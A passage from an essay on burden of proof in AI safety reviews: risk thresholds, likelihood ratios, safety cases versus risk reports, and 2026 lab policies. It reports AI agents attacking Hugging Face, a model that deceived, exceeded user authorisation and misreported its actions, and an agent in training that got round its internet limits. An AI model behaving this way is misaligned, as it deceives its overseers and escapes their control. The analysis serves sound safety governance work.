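L has to be an average because an unsafe system may never harm anyone. Suppose a system would bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (these figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented). If unsafe systems have a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion, or $99 billion after subtracting the benefits. If the chance is only 1%, the net loss is $9 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. The reviewer therefore needs a rough estimate of how far an unsafe system's risk would exceed the bound.

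At a baseline risk of 30%, the odds of danger are 3:7. A threshold of 1% corresponds to odds of 1:99. To lower the risk from 30% to 1%, the reviewer needs evidence that is about 42 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, because (3/7) / (1/99) ≈ 42.

| Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Threshold | Evidence of safety needed from a 30% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
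| 9 | 10% | About 4 to 1 |
| 99 | 1% | About 42 to 1 |
| 999 | 0.1% | About 430 to 1 |

In an earlier example, a strong argument was six times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and it lowered the risk from 30% to 7%. That is still far above a threshold of 1%, and even two independent arguments of that strength would leave the risk at 1.2%. The absence of the argument raised the risk to 49%, but the system would have failed the threshold even if the absence were not evidence of danger, because the risk was already 30%.

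In that example, the rise from 30% to 49% changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures, which means the loss is between about 1 and 2.3 times the benefit. The loss from a catastrophe would normally be much larger, which puts the threshold below 30%. With a threshold of 10%, a strong argument would have secured permission. Without one, the developer is refused because it didn't supply that reassurance, whether or not the failure is suspicious.

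The formula's result is only as reliable as the values used for B and L, and people will disagree about both. The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss has a threshold of about 9% for itself, while the threshold for everyone together is still 1%. This is one reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone, even if its estimate of *p* is honest.

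### Where the strength of the evidence matters

The strength of a gap as evidence of danger affects some decisions, most obviously when the baseline risk is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer has made a small change to a model with a good record, and the reviewer puts the baseline risk at 0.5%. If the threshold is 1%, the system could go ahead without any new argument. A gap with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise the risk to 1.1% and block the system, but a ratio of 1.04 would leave the risk near 0.5%.

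Withdrawing a system already in use has a cost of its own, because people have come to depend on it. If W is that cost, keeping the system in use is better than withdrawing it when

*p* < (B + W) / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B and W is four times B, the threshold for withdrawal is 5%, compared with 1% for a new system. Suppose the reviewer puts the risk of a system in use at 3%. That system should stay in use, although nobody should release a new system with the same risk. If the reviewer then finds a gap with a ratio of 2.25, the risk rises to 6.5% and the system should be withdrawn. A regulator who applies this formula should watch for developers who release early to get the higher threshold.

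Ranking developers also requires the likelihood ratios. A regulator with one team of inspectors may have ten blocked systems to choose from, all well above the threshold. Since all ten are blocked, the regulator needs the estimates of danger to decide which to inspect first. A customer choosing between two coding agents already on the market needs them too.

Estimates of danger also affect how much a reviewer should spend on further tests. Take a test that 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones would pass, with B equal to 1, L equal to 99 and a current risk of 2%. Without the test, the system stays unused and is worth nothing. With it, the reviewer can allow the system if it passes, because the risk falls to 0.4%. The average gain is

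0.98 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.20 × 99 ≈ 0.54

The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than about half of the benefit. If the current risk is 30%, a pass lowers it only to 8%, so the system stays blocked and the test by itself is worth nothing. A reviewer who judged each test separately would never order the first one, even though three independent tests of the same quality would together be worth about 0.36 of the benefit, because passing all three would bring the risk below 1%.

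### Who has to prove what

Under the threshold rule, the baseline risk determines who bears the burden of proof. If it is above the threshold, the developer has to supply evidence of safety before the system can be used. If it is below, anyone who wants to stop the system has to supply evidence of danger. Nobody asks for a safety case for a new chess program, because its baseline risk is far below any sensible threshold.

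A regulator may prefer to put the burden of proof on every developer of frontier AI instead of estimating a baseline for each system. The developer can usually collect the evidence at the lowest cost, and a fixed rule avoids a long dispute over the baseline. The rule will block many safe systems, especially if few developers can meet the standard of proof. If the baseline is 30% unsafe, 70 of every 100 systems it blocks are safe. But if the loss from deploying an unsafe system is 99 times the benefit of deploying a safe one, blocking all 100 gives up 70 units of benefit to avoid 2,970 units of loss.

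After OpenAI's agents had caused several security incidents, Sean Heelan took the strict position in a comment quoted in thezvi's September 2026 blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Heelan thought OpenAI was treating training as something that had to happen, with incidents to be kept to a minimum. He argued that the company should train its models only if it could guarantee that they wouldn't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee was the company's problem.

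The blog's author replied that some interference is acceptable if the damage is limited and OpenAI can and does pay for it, but perhaps not if the damage could be catastrophic. This position fits the formula better than requiring a guarantee does. No developer can bring *p* to zero, and if L is small and the developer pays it, the threshold doesn't need to be close to zero.

Florida's attorney general took the dispute to court that month, asking for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. The attorney general argued partly from ignorance, since OpenAI admits that it doesn't fully understand how its service works, and partly from OpenAI's own statements that AI could threaten human survival. Courts normally expect whoever wants an emergency order to justify it, so the attorney general can't rely only on OpenAI's failure to show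 safety, though a regulator with a licensing law could.

### Safety cases or risk reports

People who agree that developers should have to show their systems are safe still disagree about what document to ask for. Greenblatt accepts that burden and thinks people should object when developers can't meet it. But he expects a demand for safety cases to produce mostly bad ones, and his estimates suggest that companies will rarely manage a convincing one for very capable AI. He also doubts that "the developer can't demonstrate safety" would persuade governments or companies to take drastic action.

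He also worries that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, especially if the company would probably carry on without a good argument. He would rather have a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including past incidents, staff interviews, broken commitments, and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The report wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outsiders with no financial ties to the company would review the report, its redactions, and any further information they asked for.

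The best reply to Greenblatt is that companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. A risk report might then conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger. That sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a safety case based on the same evidence would conclude that the developer hasn't shown the system to be safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt recognises this problem and suggests that developers say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. He would also accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, for reviewers to criticise.

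A commenter on Redwood Research's blog, which published Greenblatt's proposal, doubted that a new name would change much, because researchers who are reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case may be just as reluctant in a risk report. That seems right about the name, but the proposal's outside reviewers would probably make more difference, since they would have less to lose by describing a danger.

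The two documents serve different purposes, so a regulator could use both. A risk report helps the reviewer estimate *p*, and a safety case shows whether the developer has met its burden. The combination fails if readers treat a risk report that mentions no danger as proof that the developer has met the burden.

### Punishing developers for being open

A reviewer who treats every gap as evidence of danger may lead developers to publish less. DeepMind itself had named half of the 20 defeaters that outside reviewers found in its scheming case. If reviewers had treated each of those admissions as evidence of danger, the next developer would have had good reason to leave such a list out.

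A sceptical reader can partly deter developers from hiding gaps by treating silence as suspicious too, but only where the silence is noticeable. Suppose a declared gap delays a release by two months, and a reviewer finds 60% of hidden gaps. If a hidden gap also causes a two-month delay when the reviewer finds it, hiding one leads to an average delay of 1.2 months, so hiding is the better choice for the developer. Declaring the gap becomes the better choice only if the delay for a hidden gap that is found exceeds 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3 months. If the reviewer finds only one hidden gap in five, that delay has to exceed ten months.

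The heavier penalty should apply only if the developer knew about the gap, since otherwise it punishes honest mistakes. When a developer openly admits that it hasn't tested something, the reviewer has good reason to refuse permission until the test is done, but can still give the developer credit for the admission.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a risk report doesn't block anything by itself. Supporters see this as an advantage because the people who write the report have less reason to play down a problem, but it also means the company can carry on even if the report describes one.

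### What companies did in 2026

Under its early policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company will no longer pause if it believes it has no lead over its rivals.

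The policy's main argument is that if careful developers stop and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On this argument, L in the formula includes only the loss that the company's own decision would add. If the total loss is 99 times B and 90% of it would happen anyway, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, which would still block a system with a 30% risk. If 99% would happen anyway, the threshold is about 50% and that system can go ahead.

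The argument that withholding a model prevents little harm is more convincing for misuse than for models that pursue their own aims. A criminal who can't use one company's model may be able to use another's. But a second misaligned model adds a danger of its own, whatever the first one does. And if every company reasons like this, they may all proceed even though each would have preferred that they all stop.

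Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes later agreements harder, though he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic itself judged that the old policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A promise to pause when risk is shown to be high does little if nobody can show whether the risk is high or low, and the burden of proof matters most in that situation.

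Someone also has to judge whether the "strong argument" Anthropic recommends is strong. In a follow-up post, thezvi points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. A company's judgment of its own argument is a weak test, but a government with an unrestricted veto could use it to pressure companies for other reasons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might be a third option if it is independent enough of its founders.

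Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capabilities also needs protections during development. An internal group advises on which protections are enough, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would make a failed safety case harder to ignore. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. After one team writes the case for a training run, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent that includes a separate risk assessment. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security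 flaw, OpenAI should begin pausing all affected training.

An undercutting defeater would therefore be enough to stop a training run, even without any sign that the model is dangerous. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and, The Indian Express reports, to set levels at which a run would be blocked. Fixing the levels in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. But OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for the company. The blog post that quoted Heelan called the list a good one to aim for, but expressed doubt that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

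### Four decisions to hold back

A company's decision to hold back a model can easily look like an admission that the model is dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave quite different reasons for doing so:

| What the company held back | Stated reason | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August | More evidence of alignment needed | Missing evidence, after a security incident |
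| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | The model's behaviour |
| Work on OpenAI's most capable models, September | An agent got around limits on internet access | A failure of containment |
| Anthropic's next frontier model, November | More time needed for new protections | Protections not yet ready |

OpenAI's decision in August to put a major training run on hold is the clearest example of a company stopping because it lacked evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The hold followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI also had reasons to raise its baseline. But it hadn't tested the model the run would produce, because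 it didn't exist yet.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. In some tests it misreported what it had done. This is evidence that the model behaved badly, so a reviewer should become more worried about GPT-6.1 Astra even if its safety documents were otherwise complete.

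It is less clear how much more worried to be. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hadn't announced that the model's risk of catastrophe was above some bound, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a normal decision about a product that wouldn't have been good for users. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards". A reader who saw only that phrase could easily think some paperwork was unfinished.

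OpenAI announced the third decision within days of the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, so the two are easy to confuse, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that they involved different models. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A reviewer should count this incident against any safety case that relies on the same containment, but not a second time against GPT-6.1 Astra.

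Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that researchers would use the time to develop new protections, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the purpose was to let safety and security keep up with development.

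This shows that a company may hold back a model without a binding promise to do so. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind. In September, thezvi had argued that Anthropic's lead was large enough that it would lose little by waiting. Caution is easy when W or B is small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A burden of proof would go further, requiring developers to hold a model back until they had shown that it was safe, even if nothing looked wrong.

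### Wording the finding

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* recommends judging the quality of a document separately from confidence in the evidence behind it. A well-organised report may rest on data that outsiders cannot see, and excellent tests may be described in a messy one. The framework also checks whether a safety statement identifies its subject, the threat, the threshold, the remaining risk and the consequences for a decision, and a reviewer's finding should be equally specific.

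The following template keeps the state of the argument, the evidence about the system and the decision apart:

- **Claim:** The developer claims that [system], in [stated use], has a risk of [harm] below [bound].
- **Support:** The developer has / has not shown this. The argument for [step] is missing / weak because [reason].
- **Direct evidence of danger:** The reviewer found none / found [test result or incident].
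- **Estimate:** The probability that the risk exceeds the bound was [x] before the review and is now [y], assuming [main assumption].
- **Decision:** The reviewer advises for / against use because [threshold or rule].
- **What would change it:** [Evidence, protection or change to the system].

For the developer that tested its model only on short hacking puzzles, the finding might read:

> The developer has not shown that this model has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophic cyberattack when customers use it as a coding agent, though the reviewer found no direct evidence that the risk is higher. The developer tested the model on short puzzles but not on a realistic network. Because of this gap, the reviewer raised the probability that the risk exceeds 0.1% from 30% to 39%, assuming that 60% of developers with a safe model would have reported a realistic test. The reviewer advises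 against use because the limit for this probability is 1%, and the estimate was above that before the review began. A reassuring realistic test would lower the estimate to about 5%. To meet the limit, the developer would then need either further independent evidence favouring safety by about 5 to 1 or stronger protections.

The first sentence contains both "has not shown" and "no direct evidence", so a summary should quote it in full. The summary should avoid "failed its safety review", which readers could take to mean that the model failed a test.
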